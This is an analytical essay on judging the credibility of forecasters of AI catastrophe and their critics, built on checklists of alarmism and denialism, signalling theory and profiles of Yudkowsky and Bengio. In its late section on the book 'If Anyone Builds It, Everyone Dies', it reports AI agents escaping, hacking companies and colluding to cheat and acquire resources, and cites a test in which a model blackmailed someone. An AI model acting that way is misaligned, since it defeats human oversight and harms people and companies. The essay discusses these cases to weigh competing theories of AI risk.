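Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, examined predictions of climate catastrophe. Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), says that they collected 79, going back to 1970, and that 48 had passed their dates without the catastrophe by the end of 2020. Their findings suggest three warning signs:

- **No uncertainty.** About 43% of the forecasts gave a date without any hint of doubt. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of theirs, and other people in fewer than half.
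- **A date that keeps moving.** Some forecasters replaced an expired date with a new one and were just as certain. The average forecast put the catastrophe 22 years away before 2000 and 21 years away afterwards.
- **A leap from a finding to a disaster.** Sea levels may rise as predicted without apocalyptic flooding, because people adapt.

A fourth sign is a claim that no evidence could count against. Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to make smaller, shorter-term predictions first, so that people can check them.

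They also found that forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty turned up more often in web searches. The public therefore mostly sees the least careful warnings, even when most people issuing warnings are careful.

Sensational coverage may be a poor guide to whether a warning is true. Allan Mazur studied 31 public health scares from 1948 to 1971, of which 18 proved valid and 13 did not. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. Warnings were more often true when they came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from campaigners or government officials. This is only a tendency, as Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer and not as a working scientist.

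### Looking for denialism on both sides

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives tone this down in public. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduces a reply from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Coxon's allegation of concealment is very different from a conspiracy claim about a whole profession, because it concerned people he had worked with, and one of them confirmed part of it under his own name.

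Some of the attacks on Coxon fit the checklist better. Marcus, though a skeptic himself, reports that people lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Diethelm and McKee list this kind of smear alongside the use of fake experts.

The fake-expert item doesn't fit either side, because it requires established knowledge for the supposed expert to contradict, and both sides include Turing Award winners. Readers can still ask the milder question of whether someone is speaking outside their field. Marcus says that Coxon makes some claims beyond his expertise, and that people who fear AI takeover know nothing about how war works. But Marcus is a cognitive scientist, so his views on war carry no special authority either.

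The charge of cherry-picking partly fits both sides. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company Mechanize wants to automate work, chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They explained that the AI safety community has no standard argument and that this book comes closest to one. It is a fair target, but not necessarily the strongest. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the pair's earlier writing, so refuting it doesn't refute everyone who fears catastrophe. Among those who warn of catastrophe, the nearest example is Scott Alexander's 76% figure for doctors' use of ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor consider figures of this kind misleading.

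Marcus comes close to setting an impossible expectation when he says he has never seen a proponent explain "with nuance and sophistication" how a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, since wiping out every human would be very hard. The demand becomes impossible only if no explanation would satisfy him. Proponents often reply that nobody can say in advance which moves a much stronger chess player will use to win. That is true, but the comparison holds only if the world is enough like chess for the stronger player to win.

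Proponents can set impossible expectations too. An IBM blog post quotes Clarke's view that when an expert gives a warning, "it's our obligation to disprove it", but nobody can prove that no future AI will ever kill everyone. Clarke asks only that people keep an eye on a warning they can't disprove, which takes little effort. Soares wants far more. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 interview introduces him as calling on the US, China and other countries to jointly stop the development of superintelligent AI. The more a proponent asks others to give up, the less reasonable it is to expect those people to do all the work of disproving the warning.

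Steven Pinker's 2026 letter clearly misrepresents people who fear catastrophe by claiming that they must believe AI could become omniscient. On the other side, Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use lengthy parables and analogies in place of evidence, and false analogy is one of the fallacies Diethelm and McKee list. A parable is harmless if it only illustrates an argument. A reader can test this by crossing out the parable and checking whether any reason to believe the conclusion remains.

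### Looking for alarmism on both sides

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses no uncertainty. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the claim covers any group, anywhere, that builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques. Coxon's "could" and Hubinger's ">10%" do express uncertainty. Marcus makes the same mistake as the title, but in the other direction, when his article tells the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that he "doesn't need to worry" about human extinction by 2030 and gives no probability.

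Moving dates are less common among proponents than their reputation suggests. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 2008 or 2010, but by 2017 he was telling Clarke and Eddy that it might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew. He had given up his date without replacing it with an equally confident one. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions and explained why. The expected arrival of AGI has not stayed about twenty years away, either. Eli Lifland's median forecast was 39 years away in 2021 and six years away in April 2025.

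Ed Zitron is the better example. His deadline for the AI bubble to burst has passed, and his forecast that the companies will run short of money has no date.

The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people who warn of AI doom reconsider their focus on it if the situation in 2028 still feels much as it did before. They wouldn't have to ignore the real problem. Readers can likewise note Coxon's date, the end of the decade, and check in 2030 whether he says it was wrong or just names a later one.

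Of the items on the alarmism checklist, leaping from a finding to a disaster fits proponents best. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't show that the resulting systems will want to harm people or be able to kill everyone. Kraus's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a similar complaint in its title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Some skeptics make a leap of their own, concluding that AI is safe because many predicted technological apocalypses never came. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a common pattern in how such fears spread, but says that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

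Marcus also warns that helping OpenAI and Anthropic to grow "may prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done", because it concentrates power. He hedges this claim and gives a reason, but he gives no date or measure. Although he is skeptical about extinction, he still owes readers the details he asks of others.

Yudkowsky came close to making a claim that no evidence could count against when he told Clarke and Eddy that by the time anybody knows when superintelligence will arrive, it will be too late to act. A skeptic would make such a claim by treating AI researchers' warnings as marketing and their silence as proof that they aren't worried. Marcus doesn't do this, since he accepts that at least some of the researchers are sincere.

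### When the label assumes the answer

The main objection to calling anyone a denialist about AI catastrophe is that there is no consensus to deny. The Hoofnagles' definition requires that there be no legitimate debate, so someone who warns of catastrophe and calls a critic a denialist assumes the point in dispute. *The Subterranean War on Science*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, says that publishing dissent in peer-reviewed journals "does not constitute denial" even on settled questions. David Thorstad's paper on the value of preventing extinction is dissent of that kind.

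The label also does practical harm, because Diethelm and McKee advise people to stop debating denialists. That makes sense when a tobacco company is paying for the doubts. But a proponent who refused to debate Narayanan and Kapoor would never have reached the joint statement of November 2025, and would have left the strongest critics unanswered.

West (2016) said that Diethelm and McKee's approach as a whole could not be adequately tested. He was writing a guest post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, so he had a side to defend. His objection is weak for smoking, because researchers can establish the consensus without looking at how its opponents behave. It is much stronger for AI, where a reader might be tempted to use the opponents' behaviour to decide what the consensus should be.

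Calling a speaker an alarmist has a similar fault, because it can discredit a true warning. Rode and Fischbeck point out that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a success. A true warning of an unprecedented event also sounds extreme until the event happens. New Orleans had never flooded as badly as it did in 2005, and Clarke thinks this is partly why officials disregarded the people who said it could.

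Repeated false alarms needn't discredit a warning either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. The doctor warns against each increase because nobody knows at what dose the drug becomes dangerous, and only the last warning proves right.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates how much a skeptic can conclude from the doctor's failures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is safe at every dose, and a 50% chance that it becomes deadly at one of ten steps, each equally likely. The first step then carries a 5% risk. After five safe steps, the chance that the drug is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 33%, since 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1/3. But the risk of the sixth step has risen to 6.7%, because the danger, if it exists, must lie in one of the five remaining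 steps (1/3 × 1/5). So although the patient has good reason to trust the doctor's general theory less, the next dose is riskier than the first was.

People also apply the word "alarm" to warnings that turn out to be sound. According to Dialogue Earth, a European Environment Agency study of 88 cases that critics had called unfounded scares or hoaxes found that only four were false alarms. About a third involved evidence of a real risk, and another third were still unresolved. Mazur's share of false alarms was much higher, 13 out of 31, probably because he started from public controversies of every kind and had decades of later research to judge them by. Neither figure gives a base rate for AI, since most of these scares concerned pollutants, foods and medicines that scientists could test.

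Fear of being called alarmist may also keep people quiet. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens. Coxon's account of executives who tone down their fears would fit this finding.

### The lists as questions

The best defence of the checklists is that most of their items don't depend on a consensus if a reader treats them as questions rather than charges. In any dispute, a reader can check the record to see whether a speaker quoted an opponent fairly, or gave a new date without comment after a predicted one had passed. The table keeps the items that can be used this way and omits "fake experts", which depends on a consensus.

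| Item | Question for a proponent | Question for a skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Which evidence against your view do you find hardest to explain? | Have you answered the best case for concern, or the best-known one? |
| Impossible expectations | What would persuade you that a system was safe enough to build? | How detailed an account of the danger would you accept? |
| False analogy | What is left of the argument without the parable? | How does AI resemble the scares that came to nothing? |
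| Moving dates | What did you say when your last date passed? | What did you say when AI did what you had ruled out? |
| Inviting disproof | Which experts tried to prove you wrong, and what did they find? | The same question |

These questions are informative because a speaker can answer them well. A skeptic who names the evidence that would change his mind is not setting impossible expectations, whether or not he is right about AI.

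Someone could still misuse the questions by asking them only of people they dislike. Adding up the faults would be as bad. Suppose a careful speaker has a 20% chance of committing each of the nine faults in the two lists at some point in a long career, independently of the others. The chance of committing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, so a patient opponent could call nearly anyone a denialist or an alarmist. Readers can guard against this by starting with a speaker they already agree with and noting which faults they are inclined to forgive.

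## How the markers can be faked

Speakers can read the same checklists as their audiences. A commentator who knows that people respect admitted mistakes can admit a few small ones, and one who knows that people respect probabilities can quote a number. This matters most when an unreliable speaker can easily imitate the conduct of a reliable one.

### Cheap and costly signals

The economist Michael Spence analysed this problem in 1973, using the example of job applicants. Employers can't see ability, so they judge it by what applicants do. If a task takes less effort for able people than for other people, only able people will think it worth doing, and employers can use it to pick them out. Employers learn nothing from a task that everyone finds equally easy, because everyone will do it.

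*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short coding jobs. Before AI could write the letters, tailoring one to the job took time. Workers whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored improved their chances as much as if they had cut their bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Once AI could write the letters, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. In the paper's simulation of a market where letters gave employers no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

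A signal can be reliable even if it is easy for honest people to send, though. Biologists long explained honest signals in animals by the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because producing them is a burden. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) call this an error. According to Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, signals stay honest because cheating would harm the cheater. For example, publishing the data behind a claim is little trouble for a careful researcher but could ruin a careless one. By contrast, a 300-page report may take a year to write and still be no harder for an unreliable author than for a reliable one.

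### How imitation weakens a marker

Suppose 60% of reliable speakers and 10% of unreliable ones show some marker, so that its likelihood ratio is 6. If some of the other unreliable speakers learn to imitate it, the ratio falls.

| Share of those others who imitate it | Share of all unreliable speakers who now show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6 |
| 10% | 19% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 32.5% | 1.8 |
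| 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.8 |

In the last row, the marker has become a slight sign of unreliability. Something similar has happened to scientific prose. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints written without AI, but with a worse chance among those written with AI's help.

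Imitators also make honest signals less useful. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between tailored letters and replies from employers weakened by 52% after Freelancer.com introduced an AI letter-writer. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the difference. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may put newcomers at a disadvantage.

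A closer look can restore much of the value a marker loses to imitation. Suppose 60% of reliable speakers and 10% of unreliable ones genuinely show the marker, and half of the remaining unreliable speakers imitate it. The marker is then only 1.1 times as common among reliable speakers as among unreliable ones. If a second check catches 80% of the imitators and wrongly fails 10% of the people whose conduct is genuine, 54% of reliable speakers and 18% of unreliable ones pass both checks, which raises the ratio to 3.

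### Six imitations and how to spot them

A speaker can appear to engage with critics by answering only the weak ones. In June 2025 Apple researchers reported that AI reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain complexity. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that listed Anthropic's model Claude as lead author. It was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder, but many people took it for a serious rebuttal. The skeptic Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke". If he had stopped there, he would have answered about the weakest critic available. But he also wrote an article, linked in Willison's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, that answers seven replies to the Apple research. A reader can detect this imitation by listing the strongest critics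 before looking up which ones the speaker answered.

**Confessing trivial errors.** An error is easy to admit if the speaker's conclusions would be the same without it. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* treated a joke by Lawsen as real research and attributed it to Anthropic. The outlet corrected the attribution but added that the arguments were the same, although Lawsen had called the whole thing a joke. Shin (2025), who had also treated it as real research in a write-up for a machine-learning journal club, posted a fuller correction six days later, in which he apologised, named the author and said he should have checked the source. Geoffrey Hinton's admission about radiologists was partly about wording, and Ed Zitron said he had learned a lot but named no forecast he would withdraw. Readers can compare what a speaker has admitted with the largest error they can find in the speaker's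 record.

People can appear willing to bet by offering terms nobody would accept. Suppose a skeptic offers $1,000 at even odds that AI won't wipe out humanity by 2030. Nobody could collect if he lost. Even if they could, someone who put the risk at 10% would refuse, because she would expect to lose $800. A fair price lies between the two sides' probabilities. In the illustrative wager over an AI that escapes its developer's control, the proponent gave the event a 40% chance and the skeptic 2%. If the proponent pays the skeptic 21 cents for a ticket worth $1 when the event happens, each side expects to gain 19 cents. A proponent who will pay only 1 cent is making an empty offer, since the skeptic thinks the ticket is worth 2 cents. But people can fail to agree on terms without trying to avoid a bet, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did over the end of the world.

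People can state a probability with no method behind it. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Yann LeCun's "effectively zero" circulate without the reasoning behind them, though each man may have explained it elsewhere. A method can also be faked. If a forecast multiplies the chances of five steps, 90% for each gives 59% and 50% for each gives 3%, so someone who already has a figure in mind can choose inputs to match. Readers can check whether the total changes when an input does. The AI Futures Project's forecast changed when critics corrected its model.

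A writer can label a post "uncertain" while arguing as if certain. Modesty can be rewarded, so people have a reason to imitate it. The researchers who wrote about humble experts in Scientific American also asked 240 managers to assess job applicants, and found that a short video could change how expert a candidate seemed. Readers can test a label by ignoring it and looking for other signs of doubt, such as a rival explanation or a recommendation that allows for being wrong. Both sides have stated doubts openly but away from the main claim, where a quick reader could miss them. The AI Futures Project did this below its November 2026 title, and Narayanan and Kapoor did it in a footnote.

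**Formatting an essay as a paper.** Lawsen expected people to see that his reply to Apple's paper was satire. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him later explaining that a researcher told him conference reviewers regularly receive work of about that quality. But the reply was right that one of Apple's puzzles was impossible to solve. So an abstract and references could not show that Lawsen's reply was serious or that Apple's study was sound. A reader should ignore the layout, find out who the authors are and whether anyone checked the work, and then look up one reference to see if it supports the claim.

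### Why imitations work

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that because nobody has time to investigate everything fully, people use the feeling that something is clear as a signal to stop. Someone who can produce that feeling can therefore end an inquiry before anyone finds the flaw. Manipulators have an advantage because they don't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which explain every event easily, and official scores, which are easy to compare and repeat but leave out the detail behind them. A p(doom), a person's estimated probability of AI catastrophe, is also easy to compare and repeat, and it leaves out the reasoning behind the estimate.

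Nguyen advises being suspicious of ideas that are pleasant, effortless and explain everything. In the AI dispute, this applies equally to the claims that every warning is marketing and that every reassuring safety test shows an AI hiding its intentions. Either explanation could be true in a particular case, but someone who applies it to every case has stopped looking at the evidence.

In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy (2021) puts more of the blame on the environment, arguing that imitators have polluted the signs of expertise. Climate change deniers, for instance, set up a panel that copied the format and sections of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The publisher Elsevier worked with drug companies on promotional material designed to look like peer-reviewed journals, and when this came out, people had reason to trust real journals less. Even specialists can be fooled. Naomi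 Oreskes, who co-wrote a history of such tactics, admits that in the early 1990s she taught students a soil scientist's arguments about acid rain as one side of a debate, although other scientists had already refuted them.

Levy concludes that people should defer to authoritative sources and that institutions should clean up the epistemic environment. Simpson and Handfield (2025) object in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* that deferring uncritically is still irrational, and Levy (2025) defends his view in a reply. Levy thinks most people do better by deferring even when experts have not reached a proper consensus, as early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But whoever is right, deference doesn't settle much about AI catastrophe, because a reader who defers to the International AI Safety Report learns that the experts disagree.

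Alexander Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2016) describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which the expert and the listener both know that the expert knows more, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to give some reason for distrust. Those interests include fame and influence as well as money, so nearly everyone who speaks publicly about AI has some. Like Goldman, Guerrero distrusts polished debating, because a coach can teach it.

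He prefers to give experts a stake in being right. When people feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, the Chinese airline officials responsible for preventing failures were on a flight at midnight. There is no equivalent gesture for AI catastrophe, because it would endanger everyone, whatever they believe, so speakers can only stake something on nearer events.

### Ranking the markers by how hard they are to fake

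A marker is harder to fake when the result depends on people the speaker doesn't control. The table ranks the markers by that rule, starting with the hardest. Nobody has measured how hard each one is to fake, so the order is a judgement.

| Marker | What faking it would take | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, dated archive of forecasts on questions other people chose | Being right repeatedly without knowing the subject | The questions may not bear on catastrophe |
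| Joint work with an opponent | The opponent's signature on a false account of their view | The opponent may be a friend or a mild critic |
| Bet settled by a third party | Losing money and reputation, or being lucky | One bet is a small sample, and the stake may be trivial |
| Published data or code | Errors that nobody finds | Perhaps nobody looks |
| Admission of a large, specific error | Real embarrassment | The next forecast may repeat the method |
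| Reply to the strongest critic | Time and fluency | A fluent reply can be wrong |
| Stated probability | A moment's thought | Nobody can score it for catastrophe |
| "Uncertain" label or academic format | A template | Almost anyone can use one |

The archive ranks first because a good long record is unlikely to come from luck. Someone guessing at random has a 50% chance of getting one even-odds question right, but only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. An archive that the speaker selects ranks much lower, since he can leave out his misses. Guerrero proposes a neutral public database of experts' records, in which experts could contest entries and a refusal to take part would be informative.

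Joint work by opponents ranks above a single bet because an opponent has good reason to object to a false account. *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" take rival positions, and their authors' joint statement is the best example in this dispute. Dated predictions with a public test are also useful, even when no money is bet on them. In 2003 the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had supported the invasion of Iraq, wrote that if nobody found weapons of mass destruction there within five months, "we will have a credibility problem". Nobody found any, and Levy cites this as a test that non-experts could apply.

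Many honest people lack these markers because they are new, busy or unknown. If 10% of reliable speakers and 1% of unreliable ones have worked with an opponent in this way, finding such work multiplies the odds that a speaker is reliable by 10. Finding none multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.9.

Adding up the rows to give each speaker a score would bring back the problem Nguyen (2024) describes in *Value Capture*. A couple on holiday skipped the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. A simple number had replaced the thing they cared about. Commentators who care too much about their forecasting scores might similarly stick to questions they can easily get right. Nguyen does not object to rough measures that people choose, monitor and change to suit what they value. A reader using this ranking should therefore be ready to overrule it, for instance when a bet turns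 out to have been for a trivial sum.

### Mistaking sincerity for performance

People who know about faked markers can start to see them everywhere. They call a speaker arrogant if he ignores critics and call it public relations if he answers them, so nothing he does can count in his favour. Levy notes that some people who spread misleading science believe what they say, and that some dissenters are both competent and sincere. He adds that accusations of dishonesty seldom help, because both sides make them.

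Outsiders can't see motives, but they can look for conduct that someone who was only performing would have little reason to keep up:

- **It came early.** The speaker admitted the error before critics found it, or before admitting it became fashionable.
- **It had consequences.** A later forecast or recommendation changed to match the admission.
- **It helped the other side.** The speaker corrected an error that had favoured his own view, or defended an opponent against an unfair attack, as Marcus did when people spread false claims about Jacob Coxon.
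- **It continued without an audience.** The speaker still answers obscure critics and updates old posts that few people read.

Suppose 70% of sincere speakers change their next forecast after admitting an error, and 20% of those faking sincerity do. A changed forecast then multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere by 3.5, and an unchanged one multiplies them by 0.30/0.80, or about 0.4. Before accusing a speaker of faking, a critic should say what the speaker could have done that would have looked sincere.

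Motive hardly matters for the markers at the top of the table. Guerrero points out that listeners don't need to trust an expert whose reward depends on a result anyone can observe. Even if vanity is a commentator's only reason for publishing every forecast, paying his lost bets and releasing his data, readers still have what they need to check him.

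## Four public figures compared

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio are among the best-known people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are among the best-known skeptics, although Marcus thinks AI already does harm and could do much more. Credentials don't separate the two sides. Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, while Yudkowsky is self-taught and Marcus is a cognitive scientist.

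### The search rule

The comparison asks the same five questions about each man and allows one main item of evidence for each.

1. Did he, or a colleague on his behalf, answer a leading critic?
2. What did he say about his largest dated error?
3. If he changed his mind about something important, did he explain why?
4. What is his most specific forecast, and how did it turn out?
5. Who has examined his main claim about catastrophe, or the reasoning closest to it?

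Each item needs a date and a public source. The limit of one item keeps a man with nearly thirty years of online writing from looking better or worse than the others just because there is more to search. A blank means that no such source settled the question, not that he behaved badly. The rule still leaves room for bias, because somebody has to decide which critic is leading and which error is largest.

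### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could at best hope to die with dignity. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, worried that newcomers were taking this view on trust. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high.

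Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and hoped superintelligent AI would come first. Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of why Yudkowsky founded the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first planned to build such an AI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to succeed between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also promoted a new programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel believes that little of this work has proved useful to AI developers.

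In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with modest computers would have a few deep insights and write an AI clever enough to rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. When Hanson raised the possibility of growth by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, and that the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before nanotechnology arrived.

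Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising CYC, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand that now looks like a dead end. The other part of Yudkowsky's prediction, that AI would improve itself and progress would then accelerate sharply, is still open, but it looks more plausible after METR's report on Anthropic than it did when Garfinkel was writing.

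Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been too confident in his arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. In Garfinkel's view, the case still had large gaps at that time. Much of it assumed a very sudden takeoff, and many researchers have since moved away from that assumption.

Finally, Garfinkel charged that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's description of those years explained why he had been slow to see the danger of AI, not why his forecasts had failed.

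### How far the critique holds up

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked. He said a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky, and that there was about an even chance he would later want to correct something. He thought the selection fair because Yudkowsky's admirers already knew his successes, which Yudkowsky often pointed out. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the list, but readers still can't use the list to estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong.

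After a long discussion with readers, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended his advice about deference properly or dropped it. He said he would also have explained that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he had read old mailing lists and papers, and would have either added caveats to the example about coherence arguments or left it out. These arguments hold that a capable agent will tend to act as if it is pursuing a consistent goal, because inconsistent choices waste resources. He still believed that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

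One objection is that Yudkowsky was barely an adult, and that his website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel replied that most young people with alarming opinions don't found an organisation to act on them, and that the old prediction closely resembles the present one. In both cases Yudkowsky thought a new technology would probably kill everyone soon. Both points seem right to me. The two predictions have too much in common to dismiss the old one, but an error from 1999 should count for less than one from 2019.

 

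The weakest charge against Yudkowsky is that he never acknowledged his failed predictions. In a December 2021 essay on AI forecasts, he staged a conversation about "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, who in 1999 had expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and self-improving AI by 2020. Yudkowsky concedes that the futurist was plainly wrong. When another character mocks the futurist for giving dates without a spread of probabilities, Yudkowsky's own character replies that almost nobody gave such spreads in 1999. A casual reader could miss that he is joking at his own expense. He gives the predictions and the outcome but says very little about why his reasoning failed. He also says he avoids naming particular years because his stated numbers might be worse than his intuitions. Without dates, his later forecasts are harder to check.

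The alignment researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection under Garfinkel's post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that anyone who breaks new ground should expect a mixed record. People with clean records have often made no big claims. Ngo thought deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky had been early on a subject that many others later took up.

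Another commenter replied that the exact probability matters a lot to anyone deciding what to fund. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent engineered pandemics can save humanity in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it can do so in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, and that the higher figure assumed no "miracles". The work is only 10 times as valuable at 50% as at 95%. A non-specialist can reconcile Ngo and Garfinkel by letting Yudkowsky's record influence which arguments to read, while giving little weight to his exact figures.

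### Yudkowsky's book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI runs a companion website that answers common questions about each chapter. This counts as answering critics, though questions chosen by an author's own side are easier to answer than a critic's full argument.

The harshest full argument came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's theory predicts what superintelligent AI will do but nothing about the systems that come before it, so nobody can test it in time. As evidence that training produces "alien" drives, the book's website lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human vices,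 so the cases fit a theory of human drives better.

Neither side does well here, because both explained the same six cases after the fact and neither had predicted a behaviour that the other's theory ruled out.

Barnett and colleagues also disputed the claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods can be tested only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues answered that there is a long middle range between the two. Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and AI systems with that much power would give people time to find and fix problems. The website had already compared a slow rise in ability to raising dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that dragons don't exist, so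 nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. Their company aims to automate work, which gives them an interest in the answer, but a reader can judge the dragon point without knowing that.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have published a direct reply, and replies to other critics came mostly from the pair's supporters and colleagues. After Collier called the book less coherent than the pair's earlier work, *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied that the argument doesn't depend on a rapid intelligence explosion. Collier then narrowed her claim as a critic should. She conceded in a comment that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate, but maintained that the story needs a radical jump between the first artificial general intelligence and the systems before it.

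An exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill began worse. After MacAskill criticised the book, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI accused him of more or less telling governments to sit back. MacAskill answered that he wanted the option of slowing AI down and favoured many safety measures at once. The colleague later accepted that he had been too confident in his reading of MacAskill, though he still thought MacAskill had misdescribed MIRI's view.

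A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed how the book had aged, in a LessWrong post with the same title. They recounted how AI agents at OpenAI had escaped in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Some of the agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events partly support proponents, who had long predicted that capable systems would seek resources. But they also fit the account of Barnett and colleagues, who had named this kind of cheating as one of the most plausible risks, because people did discover the agents and respond.

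### Bengio's change of view

The evidence about Bengio and LeCun, and about Marcus's bets, is weaker because it comes from general knowledge of well-known public statements, not a fresh check of the originals. Readers should look up the dates and terms before relying on them.

Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That August he explained on his website why he had changed his mind. He had known the arguments about loss of control for years, but thought human-level AI was decades or more away. ChatGPT convinced him that it might take only 5 to 20 years. He also considered his own psychology and suggested that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work may be dangerous.

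Bengio's explanation is good because it gives his old belief, the event that changed it and a reason he had been slow to change his mind. It meets Bennington's conditions for a convert about as well as Hinton's does. But he and Hinton changed their minds in the same months, so they aren't independent converts. Bengio has also gained from the change, since he now chairs the International AI Safety Report and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

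In July 2024 Bengio published a long reply to arguments against taking AI safety seriously. He addressed, among others, the claims that human-level AI is too far off to matter, that companies will make safe products in their own interest, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that the worry is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. Bengio replied to the last claim that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe aren't tiny.

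He did less well at restating opponents fairly, because he mostly answered types of argument rather than named people, so readers can't easily compare his summary with a critic's own words. He did even worse on forecasts. Nobody can show before 2043 that his range of 5 to 20 years was wrong, and it is wide enough to fit what many skeptics expect.

Yudkowsky and colleagues list Bengio among the people who praised the book. This endorsement is relevant for readers who count the two men as separate witnesses.

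### LeCun's claims about language models and risk

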